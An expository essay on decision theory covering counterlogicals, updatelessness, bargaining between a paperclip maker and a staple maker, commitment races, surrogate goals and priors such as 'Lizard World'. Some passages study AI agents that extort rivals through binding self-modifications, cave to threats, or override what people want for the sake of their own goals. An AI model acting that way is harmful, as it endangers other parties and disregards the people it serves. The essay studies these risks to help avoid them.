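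The problem goes away when the search evaluates its own choice. If arithmetic could prove that the search never chooses some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome. The search would then have to choose either that act, which would be a contradiction, or another act that does lead to the best outcome. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that has calculated a digit of pi, because the agent can prove that the digit is odd without contradicting anything. So a method that works for an agent's own acts may fail for the digit.

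In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no satisfactory account of this reasoning, but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. Their example is good evidence that people can reason about unsettled mathematics, but it is less useful for a predictor that already knows the digit.

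Barnett thinks the theory has the agent ask the wrong question. The agent could imagine having a different decision procedure, which is possible, instead of imagining that a fixed function has a different output. Kocurek makes a similar distinction in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). In the sentence "My decision procedure recommends paying", "my decision procedure" can mean the particular function I actually use or whichever function I might have used. Most people don't know exactly which function describes their decisions, so they can reason in the second way and avoid counterlogicals, but a program that can read its own code might not be able to.

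The same distinction applies to the digit. The 10,001st digit of pi could not have been even, but if the position is chosen at random, as in Nesov's version, the digit the predictor asks about could have been.

Kocurek thinks even the remaining counterlogicals are manageable. One worry is that assuming a contradiction would make an agent's probabilities break the usual rules, by giving both a statement and its negation a probability of 1. Kocurek solves this by interpreting the agent's words differently under the assumption. If the agent's "not" no longer means what ours does, we can still describe its probabilities consistently in our language. The agent then works out what would follow by considering other meanings its words could have. There are a great many such meanings, and Kocurek leaves open how the agent should decide which are reasonable.

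Some philosophers hold that whether a counterlogical is true depends on the conversation. "If wishes were horses, beggars would ride" sounds right when we are thinking about how easy it is to wish, but "If wishes were horses, beggars couldn't afford wishes" sounds just as right when we are thinking about what horses cost. Two people can each say one of these without either being wrong about wishes or horses. People can leave this unresolved in conversation, but a predictor that offers $10,000 based on a counterlogical must specify what it holds fixed.

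*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes doing without counterlogicals. An agent starts with the act that causal decision theory recommends, then looks for processes that give the same answers as its own decision procedure, perhaps after some relabelling. It tests these matches as an engineer would, by examining code, trying varied inputs and checking a predictor's record. It changes its act only if it finds a match it can use to do better. If a predictor uses false reports, the agent could exploit the difference between the test and the real request. If a predictor edits programs, the agent would first have to find out whether the edited program still follows the agent's policy.

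## A bargain between a paperclip maker and a staple maker over a digit of pi

In the seventh case, the other party is a rival that wants something from the deal, rather than a predictor. Wei Dai described the case in 2012 in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One agent values only paperclips and the other values only staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and, depending on the result, gives one of them control of a universe.

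| Digit | Who gets control | If that agent keeps control | If it hands control over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | Paperclip maker | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staple maker | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

The paperclip maker checks the digit and finds that it is odd. The staple maker then asks for control of the universe. It argues that before they knew the digit, they would both have agreed that whoever got control would hand it to the other.

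The staple maker is right about what they would have agreed. At even odds, the swap gives the paperclip maker an average of 5 × 10^19 paperclips instead of 5 × 10^9, and the staple maker gains just as much in staples. If value is proportional to output, the paperclip maker would have agreed as long as it thought the digit had more than about a one in ten billion chance of being even. One reader admitted to thinking as if value grew with the logarithm of the number of paperclips. On that scale, 10^20 paperclips are worth only twice as much as 10^10, so the chance would have to be above one third for it to agree, which means both agents would still have agreed at even odds.

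But the digit is odd, and honouring the deal would now leave the paperclip maker with no paperclips at all.

### A rival instead of a predictor

In Nesov's problem, Omega's payment depends on what it expects the agent to do, but here Omega looks only at the digit, and the paperclip maker's choice depends on how the other maker would have behaved. The paperclip maker has a reason to hand over control only if the staple maker would have done the same after an even digit. It can't test this by waiting for an even digit, and if asked, the staple maker would say yes whether or not it was true. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post concluded that there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. The problem is interesting only if each maker has good reason to believe that the other reasons as it does.

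Another participant asked whether two such agents need Omega. If they reason identically, the paperclip maker should apparently hand over control as soon as it learns that the universe suits staples better, even if it learns this from cosmology. The participant found this conclusion counterintuitive, but perhaps only because people can never be sure that someone else decides exactly as they do.

The makers can also negotiate, whereas Nesov's agent can only pay or refuse. For example, they could have agreed to swap with some probability. The paperclip maker's ideal outcome would have been to keep control after an odd digit and receive it after an even one. A full swap is the natural agreement here because the two positions are symmetrical, but in a less symmetrical case it might be unclear what the parties would have agreed to.

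### What the winner could still gain

The case for honouring the deal depends on the successor argument. A maker that did not know the digit would replace itself with one that hands over control. If both makers instead act on the digit once they learn it, each loses almost everything it could have expected from the swap, whether the digit is even or odd.

The obvious reply is that the winner has nothing to gain. The 10^20 paperclips were available only to a paperclip maker that lost, and this one knows it has won. The commenter who made this point also argued that parties should coordinate using the knowledge they share now, not what they shared in the past, and both makers now know the digit. After an ordinary coin toss, the other result still describes a possible world, but the calculation shows that no possible world has an even digit.

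The same commenter withdrew this reply, restored it, withdrew it again, and ended up unsure what to do. They also sketched an alternative with four agents: the actual winner and loser, and the winner and loser in the impossible case where the digit is even. The four choose a joint policy using only what all of them know, which excludes the digit and who won. Each then follows the policy using its own information. This leads to the swap only if the actual agents give weight to a pair that could not exist.

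A third argument does not rely on impossible agents. About half of all such digits are even, so the same bargain may be taking place elsewhere with the roles reversed. If Omega used a different digit for each of 1,000 universes, swapping in all of them would produce about 5 × 10^22 paperclips, compared with 5 × 10^12 if every winner kept control. These paperclips would be real, and a paperclip maker that cares about paperclips in all the universes would have a good reason to follow the practice of swapping.

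The participant who suggested this conceded that assuming a population of Omegas was "cheating". The reply was that dividing many pies is a different problem from dividing one, and that anyone who means the problem with many pies should say so. As in Nesov's problem, the makers can treat the digit like a coin if Omega picked its position at random. But if Omega searched for an odd digit because it wanted the paperclip maker to win, there may be no universe with the roles reversed. Whether the bargain is repeated is a question of fact that Dai's description doesn't settle.

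### Two parties, two moments of ignorance

Dai also asked how much knowledge the makers should set aside. If they should honour a deal they would have made before knowing the millionth digit, should they also honour one they would have made before knowing that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2?

Nesov's agent also faces the question of whose ignorance counts, but here two parties with a stake in the answer may disagree. Suppose the paperclip maker's designers gave it a table of a million digits of pi, while the staple maker had to calculate them. The paperclip maker can say that it was never ignorant of the digit and would never have agreed to swap. The staple maker can say that the designers were ignorant before they made the table. A party that has lost can usually find an earlier state of ignorance in which it would have got better terms. One commenter suggested using what an AI's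 programmers knew when they wrote it, but this doesn't settle the question if the two makers have different programmers.

In Dai's more realistic example, two people building an AI together negotiate over its goals before they know how good it will be at achieving each one. Suppose it will have 100 units of some resource and will get two points per unit for one person's goal and one point per unit for the other's, but nobody has worked out which goal is easier. If they agree now to weight their points equally, the AI will spend everything on the easier goal, giving one person 200 points and the other none, an average of 100. If they let the AI bargain for them once it knows more, it might split the resource equally, giving them 100 and 50 points, an average of 75.

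The early deal is better on average, but one of them ends up with nothing and so has good reason to want to reopen it. Dai doesn't settle which of these they should choose, or whether they should wait and then bargain as if they knew less than they do. Unlike the two makers, they can at least sign a contract before anyone knows the answer.

### A trade-off between learning and bargaining power

In Dai's problem, learning the digit destroys a valuable bargain unless the makers can act as if they hadn't learned it. Martín Soto, who had worked with Abram Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that this is an instance of a general trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on information can respond well to what it learns, but other agents that foresee this can exploit the agent.

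Soto's example is Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can either commit to insisting on the larger share or wait and respond to what the other does. If only one commits, it gets 8 and the one that waited gives way and gets 2. If both wait, they compromise on 5 each. If both commit, they fight and get nothing.

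An AI that waits never gets less than 2, but a rival that knows it will wait can commit and take 8. If p is the probability that the rival will wait, the expected results are

- for committing: 8p;
- for waiting: 5p + 2(1 − p).

Committing is better when p is above 0.4. Two AIs that each put p at 0.5 will therefore both commit and end up with nothing, while two that put it at 0.3 will both wait and get 5 each. If each AI loses 20 points in a fight, committing is better only when p is above 0.88. The right choice depends on what an AI believes about its rivals before it investigates them. Soto concluded that no rule about when to let new information affect one's actions works for every prior.

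An AI could try to improve its estimate by studying the rival's program. The program's behavior is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi, and the AI may be able to compute it. But a rival that expects to be inspected has a reason to commit beforehand, so that the AI finds the commitment and gives way. Even thinking about the rival's incentives can reveal enough to weaken the AI's position.

Soto argues that letting the AI learn everything and then decide what to ignore only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on what the AI has learned, a rival can exploit it too. If it doesn't, the AI has in effect chosen its policy in advance.

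### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, each agent has a reason to commit before thinking for long. *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents are bullies, who make any threat they expect to work, and cowards, who give in to any credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same time, they crash.

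An agent moves "first" here if it commits before its own thinking reveals what the other has committed to, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. Becoming logically updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and an agent has to decide how much mathematics and game theory to work out beforehand. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two updateless agents that each want to set the rules to which the other must respond, which leads to "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

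Well-meant commitments can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair bargaining. The fair division under John Nash's theory maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The fair division under the Kalai–Smorodinsky theory gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have had. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and the first AI can use all of them but the second only 50. The second AI gets 50 units under Nash's theory, while the first gets about 67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky theory. If each has adopted the theory that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each will punish the other for asking too much.

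One objection is that people seldom fight to the death over threats, so AIs might not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can by altering its own code, and might more easily prove that it had done so. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly says that an AI is easier to trust if it credibly commits to erasing private information, but that the ability to make credible commitments also makes extortion and brinkmanship possible.

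In 2019, Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. On first hearing about updatelessness, Kokotajlo had resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Soto had made updatelessness sound like a fear of information. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. It can read a rival's program, discover that the rival will insist, and still do whatever its policy requires. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent punishes it for knowing things, and Yudkowsky thought the punishing agent would have to lose something by doing so.

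Soto accepted this account of updatelessness and said that the talk of fear had been a simplification. An updateless agent can choose to respond to information, but it has to judge from its prior whether responding is worthwhile, so two agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. In the resource example, two updateless AIs that both started with p at 0.5 could read each other's full programs and still fight.

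Yudkowsky is right that an agent need not avoid knowledge to keep its bargaining power, and this makes Soto's picture much less strange. But it doesn't show that the agents will choose compatible policies. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) doesn't show this either. It sketches results on when agents of several updateless kinds keep their properties over time, but an agent can be entirely content with how it makes decisions and still be heading for conflict with another agent.

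Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such waste. Soto replied that greater intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. Soto compared bargaining with another superintelligence to playing Go against a copy of oneself, because as both sides get smarter, they get better at finding agreements but also at finding ways to take a little more. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would coordinate easily.

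Others in the discussion wanted to discourage commitments by sometimes refusing to give way. With the payoffs above, a rival that commits gets 8 if the AI gives way and nothing if they fight, while waiting would have given it 5. If the AI fights more than three times in eight, the rival does worse by committing than by waiting. At that rate, the AI's own average payoff against a committed rival falls from 2 to 1.25. Soto asked why the AI would accept this loss after finding that the rival has already committed, and what would stop the rival from punishing agents whose ideas of fairness differ from its own. An updateless agent can answer the first question, because the policy of fighting back may have been worthwhile according to its prior. The second is harder to answer, as the example of the two AIs with different theories of bargaining shows.

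### Acting on computations but not on observations

A middle position in the same discussion is that an agent should act on everything it computes but remain updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would hand over control of the universe if an ordinary coin flip had decided who got it, but would keep control if a digit of pi had decided.

Its defender expected commitment races between such agents to end reasonably, since none of them would gain by thinking less. The agents could still cooperate in the kinds of prediction problems that seem common in the real world. The defender saw no reason to expect many logical coins. An agent that did expect them could make a binding commitment beforehand, for example by building another agent.

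Soto first answered that no sharp line separates computations from observations. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, and that none is true purely because of its meaning. The defender did not see the difficulty, reasoning that if an agent has a prior over possible universes and a definite channel for observations, whatever it works out internally counts as computation. But mathematics can also arrive through that channel, as when an agent reads a digit from a printout. For practical purposes, Soto was willing to assume that all the agents drew the line in the same place.

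The second, more serious answer was that even if all agents agree on where the line is, some may gain by committing before they compute. Soto would follow the defender's rule if everyone else were sure to, but agents with different priors might make other commitments early. The defender replied that the existence of some logically updateless agents was no reason to become one. Soto also argued that building a second agent doesn't solve the problem, because the first agent must choose the commitment before it has thought much and may choose badly. The defender accepted this as a drawback.

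The defender also asked for an example of bargaining in which logical updatelessness helps, since Soto's examples seemed to show it doing harm. Dai's problem is such an example. If both makers act on what they compute, each gives up a bargain worth ten billion times as much as the alternative. But logical updatelessness helps here only because the makers had no chance to commit before Omega announced the digit. The two people building an AI can sign their agreement today, even if they plan to act on everything they compute later. The middle position therefore loses the least when the parties can see a bargain coming, and in that case they also have time to think about its terms.

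### Limiting the damage

Soto's argument allows for partial remedies. One is *open-minded updatelessness*, which lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. Another proposal is a required delay during which each party can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that agents are under no real time pressure, because the only important deadline is when an agent looks at the other's commitment, and it can think for as long as it likes before looking. To keep a small disagreement from becoming disastrous, each agent also commits to a graduated punishment. Suppose both demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with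 47% each. Two agents that each demanded 60% would end up with only 20% each, so the scheme works well only if the demands add up to little more than 100%.

A commenter gave a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing an extreme demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the agent making the demand has since made itself as unresponsive as a rock. The post's author then reported a possibly fatal flaw in the post's argument. An agent could gain by adding an exception to its policy, giving way to any opponent that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged those opponents, because they didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, they can again gain by committing early, without knowing their opponents' policies. The author thought the commenter's explanation might be the better one, but was less certain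 than before that such races end fairly.

Other researchers try to reduce the harm from failed bargains without settling who should get what. As Levine explains, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether people who delegate a game to agents can change the agents' options and incentives so that nobody does worse, without predicting how the agents will play. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies the idea to AIs that can make binding commitments. If two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something before seeing what the other has done, the successors are likely to fight. Without lowering its demand or agreeing on what is fair, each AI could also program its successor to propose a less destructive outcome if the demands clash, and to accept that outcome if the other successor proposes it too.

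A *surrogate goal* works similarly against threats. Suppose an AI protects a factory. Its designers also make it care about keeping a lamp switched off, and it gives in to threats to switch the lamp on exactly as readily as to threats against the factory. If threatening the lamp is slightly easier, a blackmailer will do that instead, and carrying out the threat will do no real damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to build such goals into language models. One of its baseline prompts instructs the model to ignore empty threats but always give in to highly effective ones, which would make the model a coward in Kokotajlo's sense.

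Finding a safe improvement can be computationally hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards. It gives efficient methods for deciding whether an improvement exists in some cases and proves that the problem is hard in others. The parties must also want to take part. An AI that expects fights to do little damage may demand more, and DiGiovanni notes that a rival that foresees this may refuse to cooperate.

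Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making other commitments about how it will bargain, so a hasty commitment could rule them out. One critic asked why a powerful AI wouldn't work this out for itself. DiGiovanni thinks it probably would, but worries that AIs or the people overseeing them might first lock in something incompatible. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of explanation, and plans to test for commitments and patterns of reasoning that would rule out improvements such as surrogate goals.

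## The same digit used every week: learning against keeping to the prior

In the eighth case, the predictor from Nesov's problem keeps coming back. It asks for $100 because a certain digit of pi is even, and the agent pays. A week later it asks for another $100 because of the same digit. On the third visit it explains that it will come every week forever. If the digit had been odd, it would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay if the digit were even.

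The problem comes from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. The agent can afford the payments and values each dollar equally, apart from discounting later ones. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, $100 next week is worth $99 today, $100 the week after is worth $98.01, and so on. Paying $100 every week forever therefore costs 100/(1 − 0.99) = $10,000 in today's money. If the digit had been odd, the same policy would have brought in $1,000,000.

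If the prior gives each parity a probability of one half, paying for ever has an expected value of half of $1,000,000 minus half of $10,000, or $495,000. Paying for 100 weeks and then refusing has an expected value of only about $314,000, and every further week of payments would add to that. A strictly updateless agent therefore never stops paying, and for it the weekly problem is the same as the one-off problem with larger sums.

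Demski expects many readers to be willing to pay at first and then to change their minds. In the first few weeks, the case in which they would have collected the money may still feel real. By the hundredth week, they have paid $10,000 for the sake of a case that never happened, and that case is even harder to take seriously when it requires pi to have a different digit.

But the agent knew the digit when it first paid, and by the third visit the predictor had told it that the demands would never end. An agent that pays at first and later stops therefore can't point to new evidence. One of Demski's readers remarked that the predictor might as well have come once and asked the agent to commit to all the payments. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and came to prefer a different example.

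### Lizard World

The claim that an updateless agent pays the predictor assumes that the agent's prior matches the problem as described. A real agent doesn't start with the right odds, so it has to learn about the world until it is confident that it faces a predictor of this kind. It must also have nothing else in its prior that would make paying a bad policy, and Demski thinks this last condition will often fail.

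Suppose the agent's prior gave equal probability to being on Earth and being in Lizard World. The lizards admire updateful behaviour and reward any agent whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere, including on Earth. (They make an exception for their own offer, since a policy of acting to please them from another world is itself updateless.) The agent finds itself on Earth and meets Nesov's predictor once. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the agent is on Earth, and a policy of refusing earns the lizards' reward if it is in Lizard World. The agent refuses if that reward is above $4,950.

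The updateless agent will keep refusing even after twenty years on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it still gives Lizard World its original weight. An updateful agent would by then give Lizard World almost no weight. Even if the prior probability of Lizard World were only one in a thousand, a reward of about $5 million would be enough to make the updateless agent refuse.

This should trouble even people who would refuse the predictor, because the lizards could reward anything and might favour agents that would let their own crops rot on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world. Such a prior gives some weight to many strange possibilities, and an updateless agent may end up acting for the sake of one that it has long had every reason to rule out.

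One reader objected that ordinary agents have the same problem. An updateful agent might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed, but thought the updateless agent worse off. The designer of an updateful agent can choose a prior under which such beliefs fade unless evidence supports them, and can correct the agent's expectations along the way. Neither remedy works for Lizard World, because only its initial probability matters to the updateless agent. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards refusal there may be one that punishes it, so that the effects cancel. Demski granted that the danger had been overstated, but doubted that everything would cancel. A prior that nobody designed with this in mind would balance so exactly only by luck.

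### Two conditions for learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Both use a series of probabilities. P₀ is the agent's prior, P₁ is that prior updated on everything the agent has learned by week 1, and so on for P₂ and later weeks.

- *Eventual Learning*: in week t, the agent follows the policy that is best by P with index f(t), where f(t) grows without limit as t does.
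- *Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent may be slow to use a fact it has learned, but it eventually uses every one. Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and the agent computes the digit in week 1. For nine weeks it acts on P₀ and pays, losing $900 in total. From week 10 it acts on probabilities that include the digit, and it refuses to pay. If the predictor instead used a new digit every week, the same agent would pay every time, because the probabilities it acts on would never include the latest digit. This is roughly the behaviour Demski wants, since the agent keeps most of the benefit of being updateless without losing money for ever over a single fact.

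This agent is not reflectively consistent. By the prior, paying for nine weeks is worth about $43,000 and paying forever $495,000, so before it computed the digit, the agent would have given up to $452,000 to have its later learning switched off. With f(t) = t/100 it would pay for 99 weeks and the difference would shrink to about $183,000, but some difference remains for any agent that eventually stops paying. The condition also doesn't specify how fast an agent must learn. An agent with f(t) = t satisfies it, but that agent is updateful and never pays. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how readily an updateless agent can fail to learn.

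Learning-UDT is more demanding, because the agent's later decisions must be best under both its original prior and its updated probabilities. This is impossible in the weekly problem, since the agent should pay every week according to P₀ but refuse every week according to P₁.

The condition can hold only if the prior rules out demands that never end. Suppose the agent is sure from the start that the predictor's prize depends only on what the agent would do in the first 50 weeks. Then P₀ also recommends keeping the money from week 51, which ends the conflict. Demski compares this to a standard assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no traps, meaning mistakes from which an agent can never recover. An agent that takes traps seriously may never explore, just as one that takes endless demands from other possible worlds seriously may never act on what it learns. In 2024 it was an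 open problem whether one can write down a prior that is broad enough to learn from, is free of such demands, and still leads the agent to pay ordinary predictors.

A review printed under the essay favours the middle position from the debate over bargaining, in which an agent learns about mathematics but keeps to its prior about physics. The reviewer expected to derive something like Eventual Learning from a formal version of this view but had not yet done so.

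### Revising the prior

An agent could also stay updateless and change the prior. The essay *Open-minded updatelessness* develops this idea for agents that commit before they have thought of everything relevant.

Its example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her. If Alice would drive straight no matter what, the predictor swerves and she scores 0. If she would give way, the predictor drives straight and she scores −1. A crash scores −10. Alice therefore commits to driving straight. Then the other driver fails to swerve, and she considers for the first time that some drivers may be crazy and never swerve.

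A closed-minded agent ignores the thought and crashes, while an open-minded agent asks what prior probability p it should have given to crazy drivers and adopts the policy that would have been best under that corrected prior. Driving on has an expected score of −10p and giving way scores −1, so Alice gives way if p is above one in ten. Seeing a driver who won't swerve might make her nearly certain that this one is crazy, but she bases her decision on how common she should have thought such drivers were before the game began, so she has not updated in the usual sense.

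A perfectly sane predictor who knows how Alice thinks can exploit her open-mindedness by deliberately driving on, so that the idea of crazy drivers occurs to her and she gives way. She then scores −1, where a closed-minded agent would have scored 0. The essay shows that in general no agent can be both immune to this trick and faithful to its corrected prior, and it recommends staying faithful to the corrected prior.

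New ideas of this sort don't affect the weekly digit, since the agent knew all along that the digit might be even. Demski therefore also lets the prior change when the agent comes to think, on reflection, that it should have started from different probabilities. A reference entry also called *Open-minded updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence. This deals with Lizard World, because an agent that reviews its prior can decide that one half was an absurd probability for a planet of opinionated lizards and replace it with a tiny one.

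### An opponent's objections

Demski tests this position against an imaginary opponent who defends strict updatelessness. The opponent first argues that an updateless agent passes up the act that looks best in its own situation only when it expects to gain more elsewhere, and that an agent that learns in Demski's sense will eventually ignore this good reason. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is only as good as the prior. The odds in a puzzle are correct by stipulation, but a real agent has no guarantee that its prior is correct.

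The opponent then objects to both routes to learning. An agent that updates will want to replace itself with one that doesn't, and an agent whose prior excludes endless demands is deluded unless the world excludes them too. Demski grants that nothing in reality forbids weekly predictors or lizards. But in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that a strictly updateless agent would keep its own decision procedure. Demski and colleagues have since sketched some such theorems, which rest on strong assumptions. An agent with a crude, broad prior might well notice that it cannot learn and replace itself for that reason.

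The opponent next argues that an agent must trust its own prior, since it judges no other probabilities to be better. The philosopher Ben Levinstein has shown something close to this. When an agent rates possible beliefs by how useful it expects them to be for later decisions, it tends to rate its own highest. Demski points out that the comparison covers only beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can reasonably think that Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. She can think the same of the probabilities she will have next year.

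The opponent replies that Alice can then treat Bob's beliefs as one more observation and use her old prior, unchanged, to decide how to respond when she learns them. But to plan this in advance, she would have to consider every state Bob's beliefs might be in, and if they are as detailed as her own, she can't fit a full model of them into her beliefs. The opponent accepts this and concludes that updating is a shortcut for agents with limited computing power, while the ideal agent remains updateless.

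Demski's main argument in the essay is a reply to this last move. Suppose people knew exactly what they valued and how to build an updateless AI that shared those values, and had only to choose its prior. The opponent would give the AI the prior that people hold. A broader prior would make the AI sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it refuse bargains that people would want it to make. But nobody knows in detail what prior people hold. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, one that gives Lizard World a probability of one in a trillion and one that gives it one half. They can't tell which is theirs, though the AI will be able to.

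An AI that permanently averages the two candidates gives Lizard World a probability of about one quarter. It will do what the lizards reward even after learning that people give that world a probability of one in a trillion. The opponent agrees that this would be a disaster and that the AI should update on which prior people hold. Demski replies that people are also still working out which prior they endorse, so they have the same reason not to permanently keep the one they happen to start with.

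This is a good argument against freezing a prior too early, but a weaker one for refusing the predictor in week 100. If a prior can be mistaken, there must be some standard for getting it right. Demski suggests that a coin counts as fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no pattern that a limited mind could exploit. Digits of pi that nobody has computed seem to meet that standard, for much the same reason that a logical inductor assigns them a probability of one half. On reflection, the agent concludes that it should never have given the lizards so much weight, but that one half was about right for the digit.

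### Possible worlds that bargain

Scott Garrabrant and Alex Appel suggested to Demski another approach, in which each hypothesis in the prior has an imagined representative and the representatives bargain to agree on the agent's policy. The representative of a hypothesis that makes enormous demands, like Lizard World, need not get everything it asks for. A fair coin also won't always count as fifty-fifty, because the weight of each side depends on the bargain.

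In Demski's example, the agent starts with $500 and the predictor will call five times. The agent chooses how often to pay, aiming to maximize the product of its final wealth in the two cases.

| Times paid | Wealth if odd | Wealth if even | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
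| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice. This fits the common feeling that one should help the other case a little but not ruin oneself for it. This result depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, which Demski sets at $0. If the representative of "even" could keep the $500 the agent already has, it would have no reason to agree to any payment, because every payment leaves that side worse off. Demski acknowledges the difficulty and imagines that the payments form part of some larger bargain.

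*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the idea into a definite proposal, prompted by a reader's challenge to the example of the uncertain AI. The reader argued that the AI doesn't need to update, because an updateless AI can adopt the policy of finding out what people want and then doing it, just as the steel agent computes the digit before it makes paperclips or staples. Demski replied with a case in which that policy loses.

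An AI knows that people value either puppies or rainbows, each with probability one half, and it will learn which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In the ordinary version, each goal assigns value only to what the AI makes in the case where that goal is the right one. Demski also considers "nosy" goals, which assign just as much value to what the AI would make in the other case.

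| Policy | Expected value, ordinary goals | Expected value, nosy goals |
|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever they don't | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary goals, the updateless AI makes what people value, but with nosy goals it makes rainbows even when it knows that people want puppies, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Anyone who cares about puppies wherever they exist, including inside a detailed simulation of another world, has roughly this kind of nosy goal. Demski thinks human values may be nosy in this way.

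Geometric UDT chooses the policy that maximizes

- the product, over all hypotheses h, of (expected utility of the policy given h − expected utility of the updateful policy given h).

The outcome is therefore at least as good under each hypothesis as what an updateful AI would have produced. In the puppy case, switching to rainbows everywhere would be worthless under the puppy hypothesis, so the AI makes whatever people value. The AI also makes any trades that improve the outcome under every hypothesis, which an updateful AI would not.

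One critic thought that with nosy goals, making only rainbows is correct. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people want. If they instead describe ignorance of a definite human preference, then making rainbows for puppy lovers is a catastrophe the AI could have avoided. The proposal also has trouble with hypotheses that are exact opposites. Anything that helps one hurts the other, so at least one of the gains can't be positive, and the formula no longer favours improvements that would help all the other hypotheses. Machine learning methods often allow for every possible goal and its opposite. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition broad enough that it almost certainly includes human values.

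For the weekly digit, the formula's result depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses, the even side can only lose by the payments, so the agent never pays. If the whole predictor scenario, with equal probability on each, is a single hypothesis, then paying forever improves on the updateful policy by $495,000, so the agent never stops. The formula doesn't determine which division to use, so it doesn't settle the original question. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, however, the agent pays under either division, since both sides gain $9,900.

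### When the agent should count its evidence

Demski and colleagues consider a coin whose bias is unknown. All biases are equally likely at the start, so the first toss has an even chance of landing heads. The predictor tosses the coin several times as a demonstration and then once for real. If the real toss lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor may give the agent $100, depending on whether the agent would have paid after heads. The demonstration gives the agent evidence about the coin's bias, and the puzzle is whether the agent should use that evidence when deciding whether to pay.

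In Version A, the predictor holds the evidence fixed. It asks what the agent would have done after heads, given the very demonstration that the agent saw. If h is the probability of heads in light of the demonstration, a policy of paying is worth

100(1 − h) − 10h,

which is positive as long as h is below 10/11. With all biases equally likely at first, a run of n heads makes the chance of another (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in a row that is 9/10, and paying is still worth $1. After nine it is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten it is 11/12, paying loses 83 cents on average, and the agent should refuse.

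In Version B, the predictor works out the total probability that the agent would pay, averaged over every demonstration it might have given, and hands over the $100 with that probability. The prior probability of seeing ten heads in a row is 1/11, so a policy of refusing after ten heads lowers the chance of getting the $100 by 1/11 whenever the real toss lands tails, which costs $4.55 on average. The policy saves $10 only if the demonstration shows ten heads and the real toss also lands heads. The prior probability of that is 1/12, so the saving is worth 83 cents on average. The same comparison favours paying after any demonstration.

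So an agent that follows the policy that is best according to its prior should act on evidence if the predictor takes that evidence as given, but should act as if it had never seen the evidence if the predictor considers alternatives to it. Appel's example of the clue about a bit suggests the same conclusion.

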